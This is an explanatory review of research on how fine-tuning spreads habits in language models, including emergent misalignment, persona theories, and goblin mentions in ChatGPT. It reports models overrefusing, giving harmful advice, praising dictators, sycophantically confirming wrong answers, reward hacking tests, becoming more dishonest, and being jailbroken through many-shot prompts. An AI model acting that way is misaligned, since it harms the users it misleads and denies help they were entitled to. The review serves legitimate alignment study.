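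| Fault | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Analysis | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Maths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Contradiction | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Refusal | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

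These figures are much higher than the rates an ordinary user would see, because SURF searches for prompts that cause failures, but they show that such prompts exist for every model. The faults were also fairly robust to rewording. When the researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, the model still failed tens of percent of the time in most tests.

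Some of the failures are hard to explain as reasonable caution. When a user told Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that his friend was crying, the model treated the message as a riddle whose answer was a donkey. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

The researchers tested Haiku on many wordings of a similar sum, 20 times each. It always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never answered "no" to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They found no clear pattern in which wordings produced the wrong answer, and without the training data they couldn't trace the fault to any examples. Haiku may have learned a cue from its data, as Tülu 3 did, but this is an inference from the two models' similar behaviour.

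### Habits that appear without a cue

The cue explanation works best when a model behaves oddly on one kind of prompt and normally on others. It works less well for a habit that appears everywhere. If an assistant puts bullet points in every answer, calling the presence of a question the cue would not explain the habit.

A cue in the prompt helps predict whether an answer will show a habit only if some training examples have both the cue and the habit while others have neither. A single narrow dataset has no such contrast, so minimizing the loss does not require the model to limit the habit to one kind of prompt.

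Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, provide evidence that contrast in the training data matters. Models trained only on coding examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without saying so give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. When the researchers mixed in ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. The ordinary conversations had mostly confined the behaviour to prompts that resembled the coding examples.

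Dubiński and colleagues see Murray and colleagues' findings as support for their concern that real training mixtures could hide harmful behaviour in this way. The two sets of results are compatible. A model trained on many different datasets is likely to link a habit from one of them to a cue, whereas a model trained only on one narrow dataset can carry the habit over to prompts without any cue.

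Contrast can't be the whole explanation, though. Hewitt and colleagues' poetry models still wrote ordinary recipes, presumably because they had learned in pretraining that recipes don't look like poems. Pretraining must therefore also affect how far a habit spreads, so the patterns in the new data aren't enough to predict it.

Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues suggests that a cue may control when a behaviour appears without determining what the behaviour is. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the trip was a fishing trip. When asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, it gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time. Fish was clearly the cue, but the training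 data contained only recipes, so the model can't have copied harmful answers about boredom or money from it. Something has to connect poisoned food with other kinds of harm. In persona explanations, that connection is the idea of a malicious speaker.

The experiment on inventions has a similar gap. The model denied fewer true facts overall when Murray and colleagues left out all of CoCoNot than when they left out only the questions about inventions. The remaining examples, which object to users' requests in many other ways, had apparently made the model more likely to contradict people in general. Murray and colleagues attribute this to interactions between different parts of the data. The effect looks more like a change in how the model responds to users generally than a link between one format and one response.

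### Whether such faults can be fixed

Murray and colleagues find their results reassuring because faults with identifiable causes "can in principle be fixed". They acknowledge that they studied only single answers to single prompts, traced faults only to SFT data, and left the full RL stage out of their retraining experiments.

Longer conversations may weaken these cues. When other exchanges came before a question about a real invention, Tülu 3 denied the fact less often, even when those exchanges showed the assistant rejecting inventions. The training examples had no earlier turns, so adding some probably made the prompt less like them. Anthropic's published system prompts also greatly reduced the faults in Claude models, but did not eliminate them.

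After SFT, preference training and RL strengthened some of Tülu 3's habits and weakened others. The researchers found no way to predict which, but the habits generally did not disappear. Tülu 3's 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions share the same SFT data, and all three picked up the patterns to a significant degree, though the smallest did so most consistently.

Preference data can also introduce accidental patterns, because the preferred answers may differ from the rejected ones in ways nobody intended. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested for such differences in Dolci, a widely used open preference set. They found that training on it made a model easier to jailbreak than it had been after SFT alone.

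Identifying the causes is harder. A keyword search was enough for the iPhone 13, but other causes are less obvious. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automatically generated thousands of small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. Machine learning researchers who were shown a selection of these identified a resulting behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The search had favoured datasets with side effects that are hard to foresee, so this probably understates how well people would do on typical data. But side effects can be hard to anticipate in practice too. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of business skills that turned out to make it more dishonest. This was discovered after release and helped to improve the training of Opus 4.8, so developers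 can sometimes repair a fault they failed to predict.

The assistant trained on 200 cookery answers may be responding to cues such as the topic, the short and polite questions, and the absence of a system prompt. A brief message from the bereaved user shares the last two, so it could well get a sympathetic line and three bullets. A long tax question with a pasted tenancy agreement would be less likely to get a reply in that format. The remedy would be to add ordinary, well-judged replies to short messages about grief, tax and other subjects, so that the model could no longer lower its loss by treating every short question like a cookery question. It is unclear how many replies this would take.

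## The view that models infer what kind of speaker wrote the data

According to the persona view, the model that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned on poisoned recipes gave harmful advice on other subjects because the same kind of person would give both. Somebody who secretly poisons a recipe is likely to be malicious in other ways too, and a model can learn this from the human writing in its pretraining data. Training on the recipes then makes it more likely to answer as a malicious person would.

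The same reasoning applies to harmless data. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on", and then how that person might behave in other situations.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view, though they credit the idea to earlier writers. They call it the persona selection model and base it on four premises. A persona is a consistent character that a language model can write as.

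Pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many different characters. Suppose in a story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To predict the next sentence well, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The model therefore begins its assistant training with a wide range of possible speakers, and with various possibilities for what "the Assistant", the character who answers in a chat, might be like.

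The second premise is that each training example is evidence about the Assistant. Training on a prompt x and an answer y gives more weight to characters who would have been likely to answer x with y, and less to those who wouldn't. Training only has to change the model's probabilities roughly as such an inference would, whether or not the model deliberately reasons about speakers.

Third, training always leaves a range of possible characters with different probabilities, so chance and the content of a conversation still affect which one the user gets. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. A user pastes in a long series of exchanges in which an assistant obeys harmful requests, and these are such strong evidence of an obedient Assistant that the model obeys the next request too.

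The last premise is that the Assistant's character largely determines how the finished product behaves, so one can predict an answer by asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

One experiment suggests that the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model finish it. The model gave its goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Anthropic's training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

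Marks and colleagues qualify their persona selection model heavily, which makes it more believable but also harder to refute. They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains, and they accept that later training can teach new skills and that a language model may portray the Assistant badly. For example, they suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects a correct sum because it is combining two ideas of the Assistant, one who answers "no" to trick questions and one who knows arithmetic. A learned link between a wording and an answer, as in Murray and colleagues' account, seems a simpler explanation.

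### The odds after fifty examples

A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak evidence could add up to a change of character. Suppose that there are only two candidates for the Assistant, an ordinary one and an eccentric one, and that the odds before fine-tuning are 99 to 1 against the eccentric. Each of 50 training answers is 1.2 times as likely to come from the eccentric as from the ordinary assistant. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the eccentric become

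(1/99) × 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100/99 ≈ 92

or about 92 to 1. The eccentric's probability has risen from 1% to about 99%, although no single answer would have made a reader suspicious. The balance tips at the 26th answer.

The most doubtful assumption is that the examples are independent, meaning that once the speaker is known, one answer gives no clue to the next. If one person writes all 50 answers in an afternoon, the answers may share a phrase the writer happened to like that day. If the 50 answers provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the factor is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the odds are still 16 to 1 against the eccentric. If all 50 are copies of one answer, the odds are more than 80 to 1 against.

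The result also depends heavily on the factor of 1.2. With the same starting odds, a factor of 1.01 for each of the 200 cookery answers would leave the odds at about 14 to 1 against a new character, while a factor of 1.05 would make them about 175 to 1 in favour. Many assistants already give warm, short answers, so the factor may well be close to 1, whereas an odd catchphrase would be much stronger evidence of a new character.

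Another assumption is that there are only two candidates. A third could be an assistant who is eccentric about cookery and ordinary about everything else. This assistant is exactly as likely to give the cookery answers as the all-round eccentric is, so those answers alone cannot change the odds between them. If pretraining made the all-round eccentric 20 times as likely as the cookery eccentric, it will still be 20 times as likely after fine-tuning.

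Owain Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, gave a similar explanation in a 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. He argued that an assistant that was malicious in its Python code but ethical in everything else would have a very strange personality, which pretraining text would hardly ever contain. A generally bad character is a more likely fit for the fine-tuning data. Evans stressed that researchers still don't have a full explanation.

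Ordinary answers on other subjects would be evidence that the speaker is eccentric only about cookery, rather than about everything. If each answer favoured the cookery-only speaker by a factor of 1.2, 17 of them would be enough to overturn odds of 20 to 1 the other way. This agrees with Dubiński and colleagues' finding that adding ordinary conversations mostly confined harmful behaviour to prompts like the training examples. The persona view and the cue view lead to the same prediction here.

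The calculation also assumes that fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of this idea "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence". One difficulty is that fine-tuning apparently gives extra weight to later examples, which Bayes' rule does not. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made broadly misaligned on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0%. If the harmful dataset had 6,000 examples, as the original one did, each secure example must have counted about 50 times as much as an insecure one, even though malicious programmers presumably write plenty of secure code too.

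Tentative evidence suggests that a model does something closer to Bayesian updating when it reads a text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote answers in roles such as a pirate captain. Without the role instruction, the model gave the start of such an answer a low probability but predicted the text better as it read on, as one would expect if it were shifting from the Assistant to the pirate. The model's parameters stayed fixed, however, so this isn't direct evidence about training.

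### Insecure code and the classroom control

The best-known evidence for the persona view is emergent misalignment. In *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding examples with undisclosed security flaws. They removed all comments from the code and searched it for words that might reveal its purpose. The trained models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gives the rate of such answers as 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 they had registered in advance.

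Other kinds of bad advice have the same effect. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give incorrect information about car maintenance and then asked it for ways to make money quickly. Its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also made o3-mini, a reasoning model, broadly misaligned. This model occasionally described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

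In the control for the coding experiment, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a class on computer security. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, even though the model had learned to produce the same text. The persona view explains this easily, because someone who supplies insecure code without a warning may be malicious, whereas someone who supplies it to a teacher on request is being helpful.

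A referee for *Nature*, which published the paper, suggested that the classroom requests might instead act as a strong, harmless cue that overrides the broader lesson, without the model inferring anything about deception. Betley and colleagues replied that bad advice on many subjects causes misalignment, and that subtle errors cause slightly more of it than obvious ones. These findings support the persona view in general but don't rule out the referee's explanation of the control.

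Evans's team has since found some evidence for the referee's explanation. Evans told Qureshi that the team used prompts that gave an innocent reason for the bad behaviour in the training data. The resulting models seemed almost entirely aligned on ordinary tests, but misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the training context. If the innocent reason had fully removed the inference that the speaker was malicious, the misalignment should not have returned.

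Two findings count against the referee's suspicion that the insecure code had merely undone the models' safety training. Models trained to comply with harmful requests behave very differently from the insecure-code models, and base models, which have no safety training to undo, can also become misaligned.

The classroom control does not work in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases and the classroom version in 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the original order. A more sensitive measure did show the expected difference. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, on 75 unrelated prompts. Insecure code raised it more than the classroom version did on 69% of the prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions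 shared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so the smaller model may show them too weakly for a judge to detect.

### Characters that the data never names

Emergent misalignment could still come from a single distinction between good and bad answers, without the model inferring anything more detailed about the speaker. In other experiments, however, models take on much more specific characters.

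Marks and colleagues describe two examples of "weird generalization" from a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues. A model trained to use archaic bird names could answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. For instance, it said that the United States has 38 states, which was true between 1876 and 1889. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film takes place, the model behaved like the evil Terminator from that film. The fine-tuning data did not include the evil version, so the model must have drawn on its knowledge of the films.

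In another experiment, Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life and tastes, presented as the assistant's answers about itself. No single fact identified Hitler. Many people like Wagner, for example. After training, the model said its name was Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. Evans told Qureshi that the method also worked with US presidents, including early ones.

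This is difficult to explain with cues, because the data never paired any prompt with a political answer. It is also a real example of many weak clues adding up, as in the calculation with 50 examples. But it is an unusually favourable example, because pretraining text contains an enormous amount about Hitler, so a model that has identified him can draw on his many recorded opinions. Pretraining text contains no biography of the friendly, practical cook suggested by the 200 cookery answers, so it's much less clear what such a person would say about tax.

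Descriptions of the Assistant can also be evidence about how it behaves, even without demonstrations. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model applied this fact about the character and answered in German, although it had seen no demonstrations of this.

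### Traces of personas inside the model

If training selects from characters that a model already has, the model's internal activity should contain traces of them. OpenAI looked for these traces with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers trained it on activity from GPT-4o's base model because they assumed that the important features had formed in pretraining.

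One feature became notably more active after fine-tuning on incorrect information than after fine-tuning on correct information. In ordinary internet text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal and a scheming fictional villain. The researchers then changed the feature's strength directly, a method known as steering. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost completely in the one trained on insecure code but less in one trained on bad legal information, so the feature is probably not the only cause.

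OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that fine-tuning on bad advice had weakened. The most weakened feature responds to explanatory writing and is especially active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and their answers stayed coherent. However, weakening features of this kind in the original model often caused little misalignment. Losing the usual Assistant character seems to let the model adopt another one without determining which.

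*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Steering randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect, which suggests that general disruption of the model doesn't explain it. But only 20% of the features picked for their apparent meaning could induce misalignment, so a label that suggests villainy is a poor guide to what a feature does.

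### Blocking a persona during training

The persona view implies that the relevant character exists before harmful fine-tuning starts. Nadaf tested this by looking for the character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in its internal activity therefore had to come from the description of the speaker.

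For each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarised these differences as a subspace, a set of four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional internal state. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random ones. The model therefore represents a reckless speaker similarly whether the subject is code or sport. The shared part of these subspaces overlaps less, by 0.182, with the corresponding part for writing style.

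Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the persona subspace from its internal state h:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the persona subspace. Removing this subspace reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. When the persona subspace was added to a model with no harmful fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

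The subspace clearly matters, but what it represents is less clear. The blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data, so Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also extracted the subspace from a finished assistant, so it may have come from assistant training, whereas, according to the persona selection model, pretraining supplies the characters. OpenAI's features are better evidence for that premise, since they come from a base model.

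Nadaf also tested whether bad data has a broader effect when it covers more subjects. On the persona view it should, because someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be generally malicious than someone who gives it on one. With the total amount of bad data fixed, 26.9% of answers were misaligned after training on four subjects, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one. This difference was not statistically reliable, and 41.0% of answers were misaligned after training on a mixture of two subjects. A measure based on the probabilities of prepared answers supported the prediction, but the effect was small.

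### Stories about other people

A model can also change its behaviour after training on stories that don't involve an AI assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person seeking advice insults a helpful character, who then starts to give subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user became rude, but never when the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

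In a second experiment, the stories hinted at a character's dislike of spreadsheets only through descriptions of body language. The character gave good advice about spreadsheets and never complained. An assistant trained on these stories still became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. The stories stated no preference for it to copy, so it must have picked up the implied attitude.

These results support the idea that models infer hidden traits, but they don't fit the persona selection model neatly, as the researchers acknowledge. If asked, a helpful Assistant could write a story about a spiteful adviser. Under the persona selection model, the story is evidence about the adviser's character, so training on it shouldn't make the Assistant spiteful.

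Defenders could answer that the stories change how the model represents the behaviour of helpful people in general, including the Assistant. Another of the experiments supports this. In a set of stories, the helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits. For example, when told not to do something, the helpful characters talked about bees and the dismissive ones talked about crows. The default assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit, but it picked up more of the unhelpful characters' habit when a system prompt told it to be unhelpful. If this answer is right, fine-tuning can change the characters a model is able to play as well as select among them.

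The same effect may help explain a result from Vetter and colleagues. They searched a million web documents for the texts that most activated their harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. Villains don't much resemble an assistant, so training on stories about them may change the assistant little. But the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing could also explain the difference, and the persona view doesn't obviously predict that either would matter so much.

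### Whether the new character is coherent

If harmful training produced one malicious character, one might expect the model's descriptions of itself to match its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets. They then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

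Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when the researchers collected ten answers to each question, the insecure-code model gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of questions, the security model to 97% and the legal model to 92%. When asked to choose between its own answer and an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was fairly harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

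These results don't contradict Marks and colleagues outright, because they never claimed that the Assistant is a single coherent persona. A deceptive character might also lie about being aligned. But if both a confession and a denial can count as signs of malice, the theory needs an independent way to tell which character the training selected.

Costa and Vicente (2026) raise a different objection in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, arguing that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. They asked four models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, repeating every question ten times. After training on insecure code, the characters' views became more extreme. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after training on secure code. The models also became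 less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character.

Much of this damage seems to come from fine-tuning in general. The consistency measure fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. Costa and Vicente also examined the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-235B. In its final layer, training on insecure code reduced the number of effective directions along which the characters varied by about 10%, roughly 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged across all layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. The results for this model are also hard to interpret because both kinds of training made its ordinary answers badly incoherent. Its average coherence score fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 51.2 after training on insecure code and 45.6 after training on secure code.

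Costa and Vicente's comparison of moral values is a stronger challenge to the persona selection model. When the original models played explicitly toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code rated both highly when they answered without a role, and switching to one of those characters would not produce such answers. Defenders can reply that the researchers tried only some of the possible characters, and that a model could select a darker character while also becoming worse at portraying it. Costa and Vicente accept that both changes can happen together. They propose training a model on harmful data with an extra loss term that preserves its role-play answers, to see whether the Assistant would still become malicious.

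## The view that training changes a default shared by every context

The same model can be a patient tutor in one company's app and a brisk travel agent in another's, with only the system prompt changed. If these roles are variations on one default, the way the model answers when given no role, then training that changes the default will change the roles too. This could happen even if every training example came with the same unusual system prompt. Unlike the persona view, which is about what a model infers from its training data, this view is about which part of the model the training changes.

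### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and the company traced it to Nerdy, an optional personality whose system prompt described a playful and wise mentor.

Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblins. Their rate of goblins per response, divided by the rate in all other responses, was

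(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

A prompt that asks for playful language will produce some whimsy by itself, but OpenAI also found a cause in RL. It compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased under the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

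Two rates can rise by the same proportion but by very different absolute amounts. Suppose 78 goblins appear in every 10,000 Nerdy answers and one in every 10,000 other answers, and training triples both rates. Nerdy answers gain 156 goblins per 10,000 and the others gain two. Someone who never chose Nerdy would hardly notice the increase, but because there are 39 times as many other answers, they would still contain a third of all the goblins.

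Equal proportional growth is what a change in a shared default would produce. For a rare word, one can write

ln p(goblin | context) ≈ d + c

where d is the same in every context and c depends on the system prompt. Raising d by ln 3, or about 1.1, triples the rate everywhere and leaves the ratio of 78 as it was. Raising c for the Nerdy prompt would triple the rate in Nerdy answers only. OpenAI's observation looks more like a change in d, though this formula is only a way of picturing it.

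There was also a second route. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as demonstrations. Once RL had made goblins more common, some of these answers contained them, and SFT then taught the model to reproduce every word, goblins included. The next batch of answers could contain still more. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

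OpenAI's evidence doesn't show how much each route contributed. The rise in samples without the Nerdy prompt suggests that some of the spread happened directly, during RL. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Reused answers may have carried the habit over, but the faulty reward may have contributed too, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause.

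OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

This explanation does not require the model to have inferred a speaker. A forum essay, *the goblins are the paperclips*, makes this point by attributing the spread to "gradient flow through shared parameters" and recycled outputs. Its author also suspects that there are many more such leaks than the known cases, because a slight change in formatting or tool use is harder to search for than a single odd noun.

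### The Persona Hierarchy Model

A shared default would explain why a habit spreads, but some habits stay with the system prompt they were learned under. To explain the difference, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a default persona influences the model's behaviour in every context, and that particular system prompts add local personas on top of it. In their account, if the training context brings out a persona close to the default, training changes the default and the behaviour spreads. If it brings out a very different persona, training mostly changes that local persona and the behaviour stays in that context.

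One of their experiments shows that a system prompt doesn't fully replace the default. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests only lowered the rate to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

To measure how far a behaviour spreads, they defined the narrowness of training under a system prompt s as

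Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(s′; s) over other prompts s′

Here B(s′; s) is how often a model trained under s shows the behaviour when tested under s′. The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. For example, after Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. Its narrowness was therefore 9.6 points, which is low. A low score shows that the behaviour spread broadly only if the model has learned it, since a model that learned nothing would score zero.

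Zhao and colleagues trained models on four behaviours:

- *Goblins.* Every answer mentions one, whatever the question.
- *Short reasoning.* The model solves maths problems in fewer words.
- *Sycophancy.* The training examples praise users who have correctly worked out a greatest common divisor, and the test is whether the model also confirms wrong answers.
- *Reward hacking.* The model writes code that passes the tests it can see without solving the problem.

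They taught each of the four behaviours to Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct under 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. They then tested each model under its own prompt and the others. The prompts included ordinary jobs such as secretary, odder roles such as amnesiac, and a string of random characters.

They measured each prompt's distance from the default before any of this training. They gave the original model 10,000 passages of web text under the prompt, recorded its internal state at the last input token, and averaged the results into one vector, μ(s). They did the same without an added system prompt to get μ(default). The distance is then

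1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))

averaged over a band of middle layers. It is zero when the two vectors point the same way.

Prompts further from the default gave narrower learning. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The abstract describes a positive correlation between narrowness and *similarity* to the default, which would mean the opposite. The main text and the results make it clear that narrowness rises with distance.)

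A correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variation, and one of 0.59 for only about a third. Each behaviour also contributes only 15 prompts per model, and the strength of the relationship differs between behaviours. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank training contexts by how narrow the learning is likely to be, not to estimate how far a given habit will spread.

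### Locating the habit

The correlation doesn't show which part of the model has changed. Zhao and colleagues investigated this with activation patching. They ran a fine-tuned model on a prompt but replaced its internal state at certain tokens, in one layer, with the original model's state on the same prompt. If the habit became less frequent, the replaced states must have helped produce it.

The researchers patched the tokens of either the system prompt and the header that opens the user's turn, or the header that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in every conversation. Patching the system prompt greatly reduced the goblin habit in models that had learned it narrowly, while patching the assistant header had little effect. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" showed the reverse. For reward hacking, the assistant header mattered more in most models, but the system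 prompt mattered more as narrowness increased.

The patching result adds to the correlation by showing that narrow and broad learning tend to change the model's processing at different points in the conversation. This does not follow merely from the fact that a habit limited to one system prompt must depend on that prompt somehow. The patched models still received the whole prompt, and patching removed only what fine-tuning had changed in how they processed it.

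A patch often had only a partial effect. In one model, patching the assistant header at layer 16 reduced reward hacking from 72% to 46%. The fine-tuned parameters in all the other layers were still active, so the header may also have contributed to the remaining 46%. Patching the early or late layers made almost no difference.

### Moving a context towards the default

Strange prompts differ from plain ones in many ways, so something other than distance might explain why learning under them is narrow. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried to change the distance and see whether the narrowness changed too.

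They first trained a model on one behaviour with no system prompt, then trained it on the same or another behaviour under one of three system prompts. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared without the second stage's prompt when both stages taught the same behaviour.

| Behaviour | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
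| Reward hacking | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

The narrowness of goblins fell from 63.5 points without the first stage to 4.8 with it. Much of that fall is trivial, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. The second stage then raised the share of answers mentioning goblins outside its own prompt from 46.4% to 68.0%. This rise is more informative, because the second stage alone put goblins in almost none of those answers.

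This complication mostly disappeared when the two stages taught different behaviours. Training on goblins before sycophancy reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 points to 7.4. The goblin training also moved the second-stage prompts closer to the default. But training changes many things at once, so the smaller distance may not have caused the drop in narrowness.

In their next experiment, Zhao and colleagues deliberately changed the distance by training a model under a role prompt to give the answers it would have given with no system prompt. This training used 8,000 passages of web text unrelated to the four behaviours. They then taught the model a behaviour under the same role. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations they tried. For reward hacking, it fell from 18.5 to −0.1 points under a playful mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 under a competitive character.

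This is the best evidence that distance has a causal effect, but the size of the effect varied. The playful mentor's goblins were still very narrow afterwards, at 51.3 points compared with 61.9 before. In a control, Zhao and colleagues trained a different role to imitate an amnesiac, which left the playful mentor's distance from the default nearly unchanged. The narrowness of sycophancy still fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points, compared with 5.6 when the mentor was aligned with the default. Some of the reduction may therefore come from extra training of this sort, whichever role is trained. The main intervention also teaches the model to disregard the role prompt. A model that has learned to answer the same way in two contexts would probably carry a new habit from one to the other, whether or not either is a default.

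The figure of 61.9 points is surprising because the playful mentor's system prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In ChatGPT, goblin mentions spread from Nerdy to other contexts, but in this small experiment they mostly appeared only under the mentor prompt. Part of the explanation is that narrowness measures absolute differences. If 10% of Nerdy answers in ChatGPT had mentioned a goblin, the rate elsewhere would have been about 10/78, or 0.13%, and Zhao and colleagues' measure would have given 9.9 points out of a possible 10, so ChatGPT's goblin mentions would also count as narrow. OpenAI also used RL and reused the model's answers, while the small experiment did neither.

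### Shared tokens or a shared persona

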